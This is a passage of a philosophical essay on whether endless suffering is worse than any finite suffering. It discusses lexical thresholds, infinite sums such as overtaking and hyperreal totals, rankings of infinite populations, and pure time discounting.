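Another objection to thresholds moves from agony to mild pain in small steps instead of leaping from agony to itching. On a scale from 0 to 100, start with one year of suffering at intensity 100. Ten years at 99 seem worse, since the pain is hardly milder and lasts ten times as long. A hundred years at 98 seem worse again. Each step lowers the intensity by one point and multiplies the length by ten, so after 99 steps we reach 10^99 years at intensity 1. "Worse than" is normally taken to be *transitive*, meaning that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. On that assumption, 10^99 years of very mild pain are worse than the year of agony, and endless pain at intensity 1 is worse still. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, attributes many people's view that lexical views are implausible to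 arguments of this type.

The argument needs only an ordinal scale, so doubts about whether we can measure suffering don't undermine it. It also differs from the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain supposedly makes no difference, because every step in this argument makes things definitely worse. Parfit draws the same contrast for his similar argument about populations.

A defender of a threshold must therefore reject at least one step. A general result proved by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz implies that, somewhere on the scale, enough suffering at one intensity is worse than any amount one point lower. Suppose a thousand years at 100 are worse than any number of years at 1. Either they are also worse than any number of years at 99, so the break falls between 100 and 99, or some number of years at 99 is at least as bad as they are. In the second case, those years at 99 are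 also worse than any number of years at 1, and we can repeat the argument with 98, and so on down the scale until we find the break. If it comes at 50, some stretch of suffering at 50 is worse than 10^51 years at 49, or even 10^500.

How abrupt the break must be depends on a further assumption, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call *independence*. For suffering, it implies that replacing one part of a whole with something at least as bad never makes the whole less bad. Under independence, *a single year* at some intensity must be worse than any number of years one point lower. Without it, the break can be gentler. They give a small example with three kinds of good, which works equally well for pain. Let one spell of severe, moderate and mild pain have a badness of 5, 3 and 2, and let each further spell of the same kind add half as much as the one before:

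| | One spell | Two spells | Three spells | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| **Moderate** | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| **Mild** | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One severe spell is worse than any number of mild ones, whose total badness never reaches 4. But three moderate spells are worse than one severe spell, and three mild spells are worse than one moderate spell. So severe pain has strong priority over mild pain, although no kind of pain has strong priority over the next milder kind. Vinding replies to the small-steps argument along these lines in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020). He uses concrete examples of a formal result to show that extreme suffering can have lexical priority without some of the usual difficulties.

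The reply rebuts the charge that a single spell must be worse than any number of slightly milder ones. But the general result still applies, since two severe spells (7.5) are worse than any number of moderate ones (under 6). The example also assumes that each repeated pain counts for less than the one before, which is hard to accept for someone in the middle of them.

Another reply is to place the threshold at unbearable suffering, which gives a reason for the series to break at that point. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* recommends describing the steps by the sufferer's state of mind rather than by the cause of the pain. A slightly hotter iron is a small step in temperature, but it may be the step at which a person can no longer endure the pain and can only beg for it to end. Neighbouring steps in the series would then differ greatly in what matters.

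Whether people can consent to a pain may also depend on how long they expect it to last. Someone may accept an hour of toothache but be unable to accept a toothache they know will never stop. Endlessness could then make a bearable pain unbearable, but only because the sufferer believes the pain is endless, as with despair.

Knutsson describes further replies. Mozaffar Qizilbash points out that words such as "serious" are vague, so serious illness might be worse than any amount of non-serious illness even though no illness has this priority over a slightly milder one. Other replies give up *completeness*, the assumption that of any two stretches of suffering, one is at least as bad as the other. Someone who defends a threshold then needs to claim only that, for some amount of the greater pain, no amount of the slightly milder pain is worse. The two may not be comparable. This seems to me the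 reply that gives up the least, because it is hard to believe there is always a fact about whether 10^50 years at 50 are worse than 10^51 years at 49.

### Capping the badness of a life

Another way to resist the itch calculation is to cap how bad one life can be, but the obvious kind of cap still makes the endless itch worse than the agony. Suppose a life with S units of suffering has a badness of 1,000 × S / (S + 1,000), which always stays below 1,000. The million years of agony contain a billion units, so their badness is about 999.999. The badness of the endless itch approaches 1,000 and passes that of the agony after a trillion years, the same point as without the cap. The cap only reduces the difference between them to about a thousandth of a point.

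The ranking reverses only if each intensity has its own cap, with lower caps for milder pains, as in the table above. If each further year at a given intensity counts half as much as the one before, the million years of agony total almost 2,000 and the endless itch totals 0.002.

But if someone has already spent twenty years in agony and will otherwise remain in it for ever, all the remaining years together add only about 0.0019 to the total. Releasing this person would do slightly less good than sparing someone else the endless itch. A slower decline would postpone the problem, but with any cap that the total approaches, the rest of an endless torment eventually adds almost nothing. If the total reaches the cap, as in the second of Kraut's four possibilities, the rest adds nothing, and even the same-intensity claim fails.

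The reverse of Parfit's choice breaks down here too. It is fairly easy to believe that the millionth year of muzak adds little to a life. It is much harder to believe that the millionth year of agony, which hurts as much as the first, adds little badness. Parfit discussed similar limits on how much extra people add to the value of a population, and he thought that the badness of an additional life of unbearable suffering should never shrink because others are already suffering. The same seems true of an additional year. (Caps also have a use in choices under risk, which does not depend on the itch.)

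### Giving up transitivity

The remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to accept every small step and still hold that the year of agony is worse than the 10^99 years of mild pain. In arguments from the 1990s that Knutsson cites, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question the transitivity of "better than" for reasons of this kind. Knutsson reports that on their view, intensity takes priority over duration when the difference between two pains is large enough, as it is between intensities 100 and 1 but not between 100 and 99, where duration determines which is worse.

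This fits most people's judgments about each pair better than any other response. The problem arises when we have to choose among all the options at once. Each of the hundred stretches of suffering is worse than some other, so none is the least bad, and someone who can prevent all but one has no best choice.

Moving between the options one at a time is no better. A person facing 10^99 years at intensity 1 would pay a little to have 10^98 years at intensity 2 instead, since that is less bad, and would keep paying for similar trades until they faced one year at intensity 100. They would then pay to exchange that for 10^99 years at intensity 1, which puts them back where they started after a hundred payments.

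Critics therefore treat the cycle as a sign that one of the judgments is mistaken. Temkin and Rachels can answer that each judgment is more certain than transitivity. If they are right, the any-intensity claim still fails, because the year of agony would be worse than the mild pain at the end of the series even if that pain lasted forever.

### Adding across people

The totals so far have each added up suffering within one person's life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that priority can appear in how the parts of a life combine or in how different lives combine, and that a view about one doesn't commit anyone to the same view about the other. A person can therefore add up suffering over the years of one life but refuse to add it up across different people. Knutsson doubts that sums across people make sense.

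Suppose we can either free one person from a thousand years of torment, which amounts to a million units of suffering, or spare a trillion people a headache of one unit each. If we add up all the suffering, sparing the headaches prevents a million times as much. Many philosophers resist choosing on this basis because no single person suffers the trillion units, and each person with a headache has a much weaker complaint than the person in torment.

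The strictest alternative to full addition compares complaints one by one and gives priority to the strongest. A more moderate view, *limited aggregation*, allows us to add complaints across people, but only if each is large enough to be relevant beside the strongest complaint on the other side. On this view, many lost legs might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

Some moral views do not add up small complaints from different people. On these views, one person's endless torment can take priority over any number of other people's headaches, because the torment is a single complaint. But the same is true of a thousand years of torment, so these views support giving priority to severe suffering concentrated in one person, whether or not it ends.

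Defenders of limited aggregation must also say how suffering adds up within a life. If a person's complaint is the sum of their suffering over time, someone with an endless itch has an infinite complaint. A million years of agony is negligible beside it, so limited aggregation would rank one person's itch above the agony of any number of people. This would defeat the purpose of the view, which is to protect victims from trivial complaints, because a trivial pain would take priority if it lasted long enough.

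One could instead measure complaints moment by moment, so that an endless itch gives no stronger complaint than a brief one. But then endless torment also gives no stronger complaint than an hour of the same torment. A better measure would count duration only for suffering above some level of intensity, which brings back the threshold and the small-steps argument.

In a harder case, one person faces endless torment and a billion others each face a trillion years of equally intense torment. The billion people's suffering is finite in total, so full addition puts the one person first, as does comparing complaints one by one. Limited aggregation has the same result if a trillion years of torment is too little to be relevant beside an eternity of it. Many people would hesitate to leave a billion victims in torment for a trillion years to save one. Anyone who gives endless suffering this priority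 must either accept that choice or explain why a trillion-year complaint is close enough to an endless one to count against it.

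## What the mathematics of infinite sums allows

Adding up suffering works badly once the totals are infinite, because a worse outcome can have the same total as a better one. If one person suffers 1 unit of pain every year forever and another suffers 2, the second is worse off every year. But if we count pain as negative, the standard theory of infinite sums gives both the same total, minus infinity. The total also stays at minus infinity if someone removes the first million years of an endless pain.

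Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that all infinite totals in the same direction come out equal because the number system we use has only one infinite value in each direction. Giving later years less weight can make the totals finite, but it also changes how we rank finite cases. Two other solutions give every year full weight.

### Comparing running totals

The *overtaking criterion*, which economists have used since the 1960s, never asks for the total at infinity. It compares the running totals year by year and looks for a lasting lead. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the values of the years in one life, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are those in another, then:

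x is better than y if there is a year T such that, for every later year t, x₁ + … + xₜ > y₁ + … + yₜ.

Suppose Anna suffers 100 units a year for ten years and then 1 unit a year forever, while Ben suffers 2 units a year forever. After t years, where t is more than ten, Anna has suffered 990 + t units and Ben 2t. Their totals are equal after 990 years, and from then on Ben's is always higher. His life is therefore worse, although he had suffered less than Anna until then.

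To compare a million years of agony with an endless itch, we add up the suffering in each year, counting zero for every year after the agony ends. The agony's total then stops growing, so the itch's total eventually exceeds it and stays higher, and the itch counts as worse.

Sometimes neither life's running total stays higher for good. Suppose Carl suffers 2 units in every even-numbered year, and Dora suffers 1 unit in the first year and 2 units in every odd-numbered year after that. Over the first five years, Carl's running totals are 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4, and Dora's are 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. They swap places every year for ever, always one unit apart, so the criterion neither ranks one life as worse nor treats the two as equal.

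### Giving infinite totals a size

Overtaking tells us that endless pain at 2 units is worse than endless pain at 1, but not that it is twice as bad. Ord's method supplies the missing number, using the hyperreal numbers. It has four steps:

1. Write down the running totals after one year, two years, three years and so on.
2. Treat the whole unending list as a single number, instead of asking what the list approaches.
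3. Do arithmetic on these numbers entry by entry. Adding the lists 1, 2, 3, … and 5, 5, 5, … gives 6, 7, 8, ….
4. Count two lists as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and count one as greater if its entries are greater at a large set of positions.

Any set of positions that omits only finitely many is large, so a difference in the first few entries doesn't matter in step 4. For every other set, we must declare either the set or its complement large. These choices must be consistent, which means that any set containing a large set is large, and the overlap of two large sets is also large. Mathematicians call such a scheme a free ultrafilter.

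Ord uses ω (omega) for the number whose list is 1, 2, 3 and so on. It is greater than every finite number, because the list passes each finite number and stays above it. Ord's own examples mostly concern benefits. With the signs reversed, they give sizes to endless pains:

| Pain | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit every year | −1, −2, −3, −4, … | −ω |
| 2 units every year | −2, −4, −6, −8, … | −2ω |
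| 1 unit every year except the first | 0, −1, −2, −3, … | −ω + 1 |
| 1 unit in square-numbered years only (1, 4, 9, …) | −1, −1, −1, −2, … | −⌊√ω⌋ |
| 1 unit, then 2, then 3, and so on | −1, −3, −6, −10, … | −ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1 unit, halving every year | −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.875, … | −2 + 2/2^ω |

The brackets in ⌊√ω⌋ mean "rounded down", because the number of square-numbered years in the first t years is √t rounded down. In the last row, 2/2^ω is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number, so the total differs from −2 by an infinitely small amount.

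Yearly averages are a simpler way to distinguish 1 unit a year for ever from 2 units a year for ever, but Ord points out that they lose finite differences. Someone who suffers 1 unit a year for a trillion years and then feels nothing for ever has an average of zero, the same as someone who never suffered. The hyperreal totals of these two lives are minus a trillion and zero.

### Many sizes of endless suffering

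Endless suffering can therefore have totals of very different sizes. If it fades fast enough, its total is finite. If it continues at a constant level, its total is some multiple of ω. Other cases fall in between, with totals Ord calls *lesser infinities*, which exceed every finite number but are smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, even a trillionth. The pain in square-numbered years is one example. The slowly fading pain of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is another, and its total is smaller still, at roughly −log(ω). There is no smallest infinite total, because between any two powers of ω, such as ω^0.4 and ω^0.5, there is always another.

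Ord applies this to a proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested in 1979 that life with a finite store of energy could have infinitely many years of experience by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Ord calculates that such a future may have a value of only about log(ω), though people usually treat it as equal in value to one without the hibernation. A being that hibernated on this schedule and suffered whenever it was awake would suffer for infinitely many years, but its total suffering would be an infinitely small fraction of that in unbroken torment.

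Intensity also matters again. The endless itch totals −0.001ω and endless agony −1,000ω, so the agony is a million times worse. Gains and losses can again offset each other. If one person enjoys 2 units a year for ever and another suffers 1 unit a year for ever, the sum is +ω. The badness of the remaining years of an endless torment never shrinks to almost nothing, as it does when the badness of a life has a cap. Someone released after a trillion years at 1 unit a year has suffered a trillion units, instead of the ω they would have suffered without release.

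But the objection to trading intensity for duration also applies when both totals are infinite. Suppose the alternative to the endless itch is agony at 1,000 units, but only in square-numbered years (1, 4, 9 and so on). After t years the itch has produced 0.001 × t units and the agony about 1,000 × √t. The totals are equal after a trillion years, and from then on the itch's total is larger. Anyone who found it incredible that an endless itch could be worse than a million years of agony will find it no easier to believe that it is worse than infinitely many years of agony.

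This objection is to adding itself, so better numbers can't answer it. Ord's method assumes a ratio scale and gives each year its full weight. On those assumptions, the any-intensity claim follows for constant pain, but it fails for pain that fades fast enough. For example, an endless pain that totals 2 units is less bad than one year of pain that totals 3.

Measuring endless suffering with hyperreal numbers does not support the claim that it differs in kind from very large finite suffering. Hyperreal numbers obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so ω units of suffering are still an amount, which can be doubled, halved or reduced by seven. If endless, undefeated suffering is bad in a way that no amount captures, the reason must be something other than its infinite total.

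### What no ranking can do

The case of Carl and Dora shows a gap in both Ord's method and the overtaking criterion. Whether Carl's hyperreal total is better or worse than Dora's depends on whether we declare the set of odd-numbered positions or the set of even-numbered positions large, and the case gives no reason to prefer either choice. Several theorems show that no method can close every such gap without giving up something else.

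The theorems concern two kinds of principle. Under *strong Pareto*, one life is better than another if it is at least as good in every year and better in at least one. Under *anonymity*, rearranging the years of a life leaves it equally good.

These principles contradict each other at full strength. Suppose one person is in pain in every odd-numbered year, and another only in years 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Each has infinitely many painful years and infinitely many painless ones, so rearranging the years of the first life can produce the second. Anonymity therefore implies that the two lives are equally good. But the second person is never worse off than the first, and is better off in years 3, 7, 11 and so on, so Strong Pareto implies that the second life is better.

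Most people would give up full anonymity, since pain every fourth year is clearly preferable to pain every second year. They could still keep *Finite Anonymity*, because it covers only rearrangements of finitely many years. The overtaking criterion satisfies both Finite Anonymity and Strong Pareto, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under a rule of this type, infinite rearrangements can change the verdict.

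Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 showed that no one can construct a *complete* ranking, one that compares every pair of infinite sequences, that satisfies even this weaker pair of principles. Such rankings exist only in the sense that the axiom of choice guarantees them. This axiom of set theory guarantees that certain selections exist without giving a way to make them. So any ranking we can write down that satisfies both principles leaves some pairs unranked. Ord's method has the same limitation. If we accept only the verdicts that hold on every free ultrafilter, his method ranks exactly the pairs that overtaking ranks. If we pick one ultrafilter, it ranks every pair, but no finite description specifies which ultrafilter we picked.

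These gaps don't affect the main comparison between endless and finite suffering. In a life that contains only pain, the running total of pain never falls. It either stays below some finite limit or eventually exceeds every finite amount, and in both cases we can compare it with any finite torment. The unranked cases are pairs of endless lives whose running totals keep overtaking each other, and lives in which pleasure and pain alternate so that the total never settles.

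### Infinitely many people, and a result from October 2026

Unlike the years of a life, people have no natural order. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) therefore study impartial rankings of worlds with infinitely many people without assuming such an order. They replace full anonymity with *Permutation Invariance*, under which relabeling the people in the same way in two worlds doesn't change how those worlds rank against each other.

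Together with Strong Pareto over people, even this seemingly weak assumption rules out a complete ranking. The philosopher Amanda Askell proved this as follows. Suppose infinitely many people are in torment, and we can free either everyone in an infinite group A or everyone in a separate infinite group B. If freeing A were better, we could swap the two groups' labels and conclude that freeing B is better, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that freeing B can't be better. Suppose instead that they are equally good. Freeing all but one member of A is worse than freeing all of A, by Strong Pareto, and so worse than freeing B. But A without one member is still infinite, so we can swap its labels with B's and conclude that freeing B is worse, which is again a contradiction. Freeing A is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to freeing B.

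Goodman and Lederman then show which worlds an impartial ranking can still compare. For each person, take the difference in welfare between two worlds, and add up the differences. If the sum is the same in whatever order we add them, it settles the ranking. Otherwise, the worlds are incomparable. Suppose we add the axiom that blending both worlds with the same third world never overturns a ranking. Then, for worlds with finitely many different welfare levels, every permissible ranking agrees with this one or is less decisive. Freeing a thousand people from torment while putting ten others in it is thus an improvement, even if infinitely many people suffer either way. But no ranking that meets the axioms determines whether it is better to free every second person in an infinite line or every fifth.

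In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (6 October 2026), Dubey and Laguzzi weaken Pareto instead. The paper is about generations, but its mathematics applies equally to the years of a life. Under *Almost Weak Pareto*, one sequence must rank above another if it is never worse and is strictly better in all but finitely many years. They ask when we can score every infinite sequence with an ordinary number while respecting both this principle and Finite Anonymity.

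A score exists if and only if the levels of welfare a single year can have include no chain that continues without end both upwards and downwards, as the positive and negative whole numbers do. A scale with a hundred grades of pain meets this condition, but a continuous scale does not, even between fixed limits, because it contains chains such as …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. When the condition is not met, any complete ranking that satisfies the two principles is again impossible to construct.

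In the simplest case, with a worst level and then better ones, Dubey and Laguzzi's score first compares the number of years at the worst level, and fewer is better. It compares years at the next level only if the first counts are equal and finite. If agony is the worst level, an itch the next and comfort the one above, then one year of agony followed by endless comfort ranks below an endless itch, because it contains a year of agony and the endless itch contains none. The any-intensity claim is therefore false on this ranking. The same-intensity claim is still true, since an endless itch ranks below a million years of itching followed by comfort.

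The score has its own problems. It treats agony in every year and agony in only the square-numbered years as equally bad, since both contain infinitely many years at the worst level. It also gives a single year of agony priority over any amount of itching, the strong kind of superiority that the small-steps argument makes hard to accept. But it proves that accepting Finite Anonymity and a modest form of Pareto doesn't commit anyone to the any-intensity claim, which comes instead from adding up the years.

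### Ord's own list of limits

Ord lists six problems for his method:

1. Some totals depend on the choice of ultrafilter, as with Carl and Dora.
2. For pain that varies continuously, the method checks the running total only at whole-number times and ignores whatever happens in between.
3. Nobody has a principled reason to stop adding at ω rather than at some other infinite number. Ord thinks we might simply choose ω as a unit, much as people once chose a metal rod to define the metre.
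4. A similar choice arises for a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite time. The method stops 1/ω short of that time, and other stopping points are possible.
5. Adding up to ω seems to include too much. Every year of an endless life has a finite number, but ω/2 already lies beyond all of them.
6. The method adds up ordinary numbers and may give an infinite result, but it can't then add up a list of infinite results.

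Ord separately discusses further difficulties, including that a tiny chance of an infinite outcome outweighs every finite outcome. The sixth problem matters most when there is more than one sufferer. If a world has ω units of pain in every year, multiplying by ω years suggests a total of −ω². But a world with 1 unit of pain in the first year, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on has running totals of −1, −4, −9 and so on, which also give −ω². The totals are equal even though the first world is worse in every year. Ord also does not see how to apply the method to an infinite set of people without placing them in space.

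### Adding by years or by lives

With infinitely many people, it can matter whether we add up each year first or each life first. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, discovered how badly the two can conflict. In a simplified version of his case, infinitely many immortal people exist from the start. Person 1 is happy for one year and then suffers for ever, person 2 is happy for two years and then suffers for ever, and so on. Call this the darkening world:

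| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person 1** | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Person 2** | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Person 3** | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Person 4** | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Number suffering** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In year 1,000, 999 people suffer and infinitely many are happy. Every other year also has finitely many sufferers and infinitely many happy people, so every year looks wonderful, even though every life is dreadful. Person 10, for example, breaks even after twenty years, has a total of −980 after a thousand, and has a hyperreal total of 20 − ω over an endless life.

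In the brightening world, the reverse of the darkening one, person n suffers for n years and is then happy forever. Each year contains infinitely many sufferers and only finitely many happy people, yet every life is infinitely good. The darkening world is better in every year, but the brightening world is better for every person, so ranking the worlds by times and ranking them by persons give opposite results.

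In Cain's own version, a sphere starts one foot across and grows by a foot a year, with people scattered through infinite space. Either the people inside suffer and those outside are happy, or the reverse. He thinks we should clearly prefer the sphere that brings happiness, because everyone eventually ends up inside it and stays there forever.

The conflict can arise even when everyone is mortal and only finitely many people are alive at any time. In Cain's second example, the population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. In one world, people have a headache only in their first month of life, and in the other they have one in every month except the first. If a month with a headache is worth −1 and a month without one +1, each person's life totals +959 with the short headache and −959 with the long one. But the population grows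 so fast that at least two-thirds of the people alive at any time are in their first month. The world with the long headaches therefore always has fewer people in pain, and an overtaking rule applied to the whole world ranks it higher.

Whether it matters that one person's suffering never ends depends on whether we compare worlds year by year or life by life. People in the darkening world could instead take turns suffering: person 1 in year 2, persons 2 and 3 in year 3, persons 4, 5 and 6 in year 4, and so on, with everyone else happy. The number of sufferers in each year is the same as before, so a ranking by times ranks the two worlds equally. Yet with turns everyone suffers for one year and is happy for the rest of eternity, while without turns everyone ends up in endless torment. If only yearly totals matter, it makes no moral difference that one person's suffering never ends, and Adams's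 demand that God defeat horrors within the sufferer's own life would make no sense.

### Wilkinson's case for places and times

Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, nevertheless ranks worlds by the value at each position in space and time rather than by the value in each person's life. He accepts some counterintuitive verdicts in cases like Cain's. On his view, if a place contains the same pain every year for ever, it makes no difference whether one immortal person stays there or a new person arrives each year.

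Wilkinson argues that the alternative is worse. Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line, and you must let either every second person or every fifth person be killed. Letting every second person die is surely worse. But if we apply Pareto to persons, an argument like Askell's implies that the two outcomes are incomparable. Wilkinson thinks this would happen in ordinary life as well, because our actions affect infinitely many future people if the universe is infinite, as he takes current physics to suggest. He argues that a theory fails if it makes the options incomparable in almost every real decision.

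Positions in space and time have a structure that people lack, and Wilkinson's method, *expansionism*, uses it. The method picks a starting point and adds up the value within a growing distance of it. One world is better than another if, from every starting point, its sum eventually becomes larger and stays larger. Every-fifth easily ranks above every-second. For Cain's sphere, the method gives the same result as the ranking by times if people are spread evenly through space and we convert time to distance using the speed of light. A sphere that grows by a foot a year then fills a share of the region that approaches zero as the region grows, so what happens outside the sphere decides the sum.

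Relativity is a problem for this approach, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about distances and about which events are simultaneous. Cain had already described a case in which one observer always finds a net gain of a half and another always finds a net loss of a half from the same events. Wilkinson, in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, imagines an everlasting civilisation whose planet a visiting spacecraft sets very slightly in motion. Everyone's life is just as good as before, but under expansionism the change is worse from one point of view and better from another. Wilkinson's solution is to measure separation in a way that all observers agree on, and to use only regions that contain a finite difference in value between the outcomes. The problem doesn't arise within one life, because all observers agree on the order of the events that happen to a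 single person. Comparing the running totals of two endless torments is therefore better justified than comparing two infinite worlds.

Ranking by persons has another problem besides leaving some outcomes unranked. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

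Jonsson (2021) proposes a compromise in *Infinite utility*. He first adds up each life, as a ranking by persons does, but then compares whoever is born at a given time in one world with whoever is born at that time in the other, even if they are different people. In one of his examples, a new person is born each period and lives for two. The first person's periods are worth −2 and +4, the second's −8 and +16, and the third's −32 and +64. Every period is bad overall (−2, −4, −16 and so on), but every life is good overall (+2, +8, +32 and so on), and Jonsson's method uses the totals for lives. Because it matches people by time of birth, it can also rank many pairs of worlds that have no people in common, which a ranking by persons cannot rank.

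Jonsson's approach keeps the important point in Cain's case, that suffering happens to someone and is worse for her if it never stops. But as he states it, the approach assumes that people are born one at a time, so it does not yet cover the darkening world, where infinitely many people exist from the start.

Rankings by times and by persons can disagree only when a choice affects infinitely many people. If it affects finitely many, everyone else's life is the same either way and can be left out of the comparison. Suppose each affected person does better under one option, meaning that their running total eventually becomes and stays higher. Once this has happened for all of them, their combined total also stays higher, so the two rankings agree. Freeing one person from endless torment is an infinite improvement on both rankings, even in an infinite universe.

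## Whether later suffering counts for less

Overtaking and hyperreal totals give a year of pain the same weight whenever it comes. Pure time discounting multiplies the weight of a harm *t* years from now by e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly discount rate. At 1 per cent, a year of pain a century from now counts about 37 per cent as much as the same pain today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) says that, roughly, economists favour discounting later well-being, while philosophers such as Parfit insist on giving it equal weight.

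### The discounted total

If suffering of one unit a year starts now and never ends, its discounted total is ∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*. The table compares this with fifty years of pain at three times the intensity:

| Yearly discount rate | Endless, 1 unit a year | First 500 years of it | 50 years, 3 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 100 | 99.3 | 118 |
| **0.1%** | 1,000 | 393 | 146 |
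| **None** | Infinite | 500 | 150 |

At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the fifty years are worse than the endless suffering, and everything after the first 500 years adds less than one unit. At 0.1 per cent, the endless suffering is almost seven times as bad as the fifty years. But at any positive rate, a more intense pain becomes worse than the endless one if it lasts long enough. At 1 per cent, a pain of 1.01 units a year does so after 462 years. The any-intensity claim is therefore false for anyone who discounts later suffering, and so is the any-probability claim, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of 100 units is negligible. The same-intensity claim remains true, but endless suffering is worse than a trillion years of suffering at the same intensity by an amount far too small to matter.

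Discounting also makes the endless itch less bad than a million years of agony, which is the verdict most people want. At 1 per cent, the itch totals 0.1 units and the agony 100,000. But discounting reduces the weight of later agony too. Endless agony at 1,000 units a year that begins in 2,000 years counts for about 0.0002 units, less than two hours of pain today at one unit a year.

### Arguments for discounting

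The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting its best-known foundation. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that a few simple assumptions about ranking endless futures imply impatience, at least for broad classes of them. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, restate the intuitive assumptions, which amount to this:

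- What happens in the first year can affect the ranking.
- How we trade off the first year against the second does not depend on what comes later.
- If two futures have the same first year, we can delete it and move everything else a year earlier without changing which future is better. (This is *stationarity*.)

None of these three assumptions favours the present, and comparing undiscounted running totals satisfies them all. The impatience comes from the more technical assumptions. One of these, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call *constant-equivalence*, requires every future to be exactly as good as some future that stays at one level for ever. Koopmans derived it from his continuity assumption.

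With discounting at 1 per cent a year, a year of pain at 10 units followed by endless comfort is as bad as endless pain at about 0.1 units a year. Without discounting, no constant level of pain is equally bad, because any endless pain, however faint, eventually adds up to more than 10 units, while endless comfort contains no pain. So anyone who gives every year full weight must reject constant-equivalence, for the same reason that they accept the any-intensity claim. Koopmans's theorem gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

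Some economists have felt compelled to accept the theorem's conclusion. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) describe Kenneth Arrow as accepting, perhaps reluctantly, that no satisfactory ranking of a wide enough range of infinite futures can treat everyone equally. Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* cites a response from Lars-Gunnar Svensson, who questioned the continuity assumptions and proved that a complete ranking can treat all times equally while satisfying Koopmans's other axioms. But, as Zame and Lauwers found, nobody can write such a ranking down.

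Discounting also has the drawback of being a "dictatorship of the present", as Lauwers (2014) notes in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*. If there is a limit to how good or bad a year can be, then whenever discounting ranks one future above another, there is some date after which no change to events in either future could reverse the order.

A more practical argument for discounting is that undiscounted totals may be infinite or may not exist, in which case nobody can pick the option with the best total. The philosopher Frank Ramsey dealt with this without discounting in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He added up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of "Bliss", the highest attainable level. That sum is finite if a community reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough, and Ramsey concluded that doing so is infinitely more desirable than any other course.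 But his method doesn't make the total for endless torment finite, because torment at a constant level falls short of Bliss by the same amount every year.

A tiny discount rate is enough to keep totals finite. Greaves credits this reply to the economist Partha Dasgupta and gives 10^−100 per cent a year as an example. At that rate the endless itch totals 10^99 units, against a billion for the million years of agony, so the itch is again vastly worse. The need for finite totals therefore can't justify a rate of 1 per cent, or the conclusions that depend on it.

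Ord objects that discounting also changes how we rank finite cases. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a century of torment that begins in 500 years counts for less than half a year of the same torment today. He thinks it is rash to change our basic values about finite situations because of a technical problem with infinite ones, especially when hyperreal sums offer another way to handle it.

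Another argument is that giving the future equal weight demands too much of people in the present. Under Ramsey's rule, a family earning £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Greaves reports Arrow's calculation that, in plausible circumstances, a zero discount rate would require people to save over two-thirds of their income. She adds that the objection is especially strong because the sacrifice would benefit people who would be richer anyway.

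The victims of endless torment are worse off than anyone who might make sacrifices to prevent it. Preventing it could still demand extreme sacrifices, because if we add up suffering without discounting later suffering, any finite sacrifice that is sure to prevent endless torment is worthwhile. Tyler Cowen and Parfit, whom Greaves cites, reply that future welfare can be just as valuable as present welfare even if morality does not oblige us to maximise value. So we can limit what people must sacrifice without treating later pain as less bad.

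### Arguments against discounting

Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". The British philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) had already written that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Greaves finds it hard to see how the value of curing a patient's headache could depend on the year, if their psychology, their circumstances and what they deserve are the same.

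Ramsey himself had apparently discounted the future in an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper concerned the public one. The two can differ because caring less about a pain doesn't make it less bad. Someone may dread tomorrow's dentist visit more than next year's, even though both will hurt equally.

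Anyone who discounts future suffering must also decide how to weigh past suffering. If the 1 per cent rate extends back into the past, a year of torment a thousand years ago was about 22,000 times as bad as a year of the same torment now. Greaves calls the parallel conclusion about past deaths absurd.

If a discount applies only to future harms, the ranking of two harms can change as time passes. Suppose an immortal must choose between one day of pain now and two days of the same pain in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the two later days count for about three-quarters of a day, so he picks them. A century later he gives both options full weight and wishes he had chosen the single day. He has learned nothing new, and he could have foreseen the regret when he chose.

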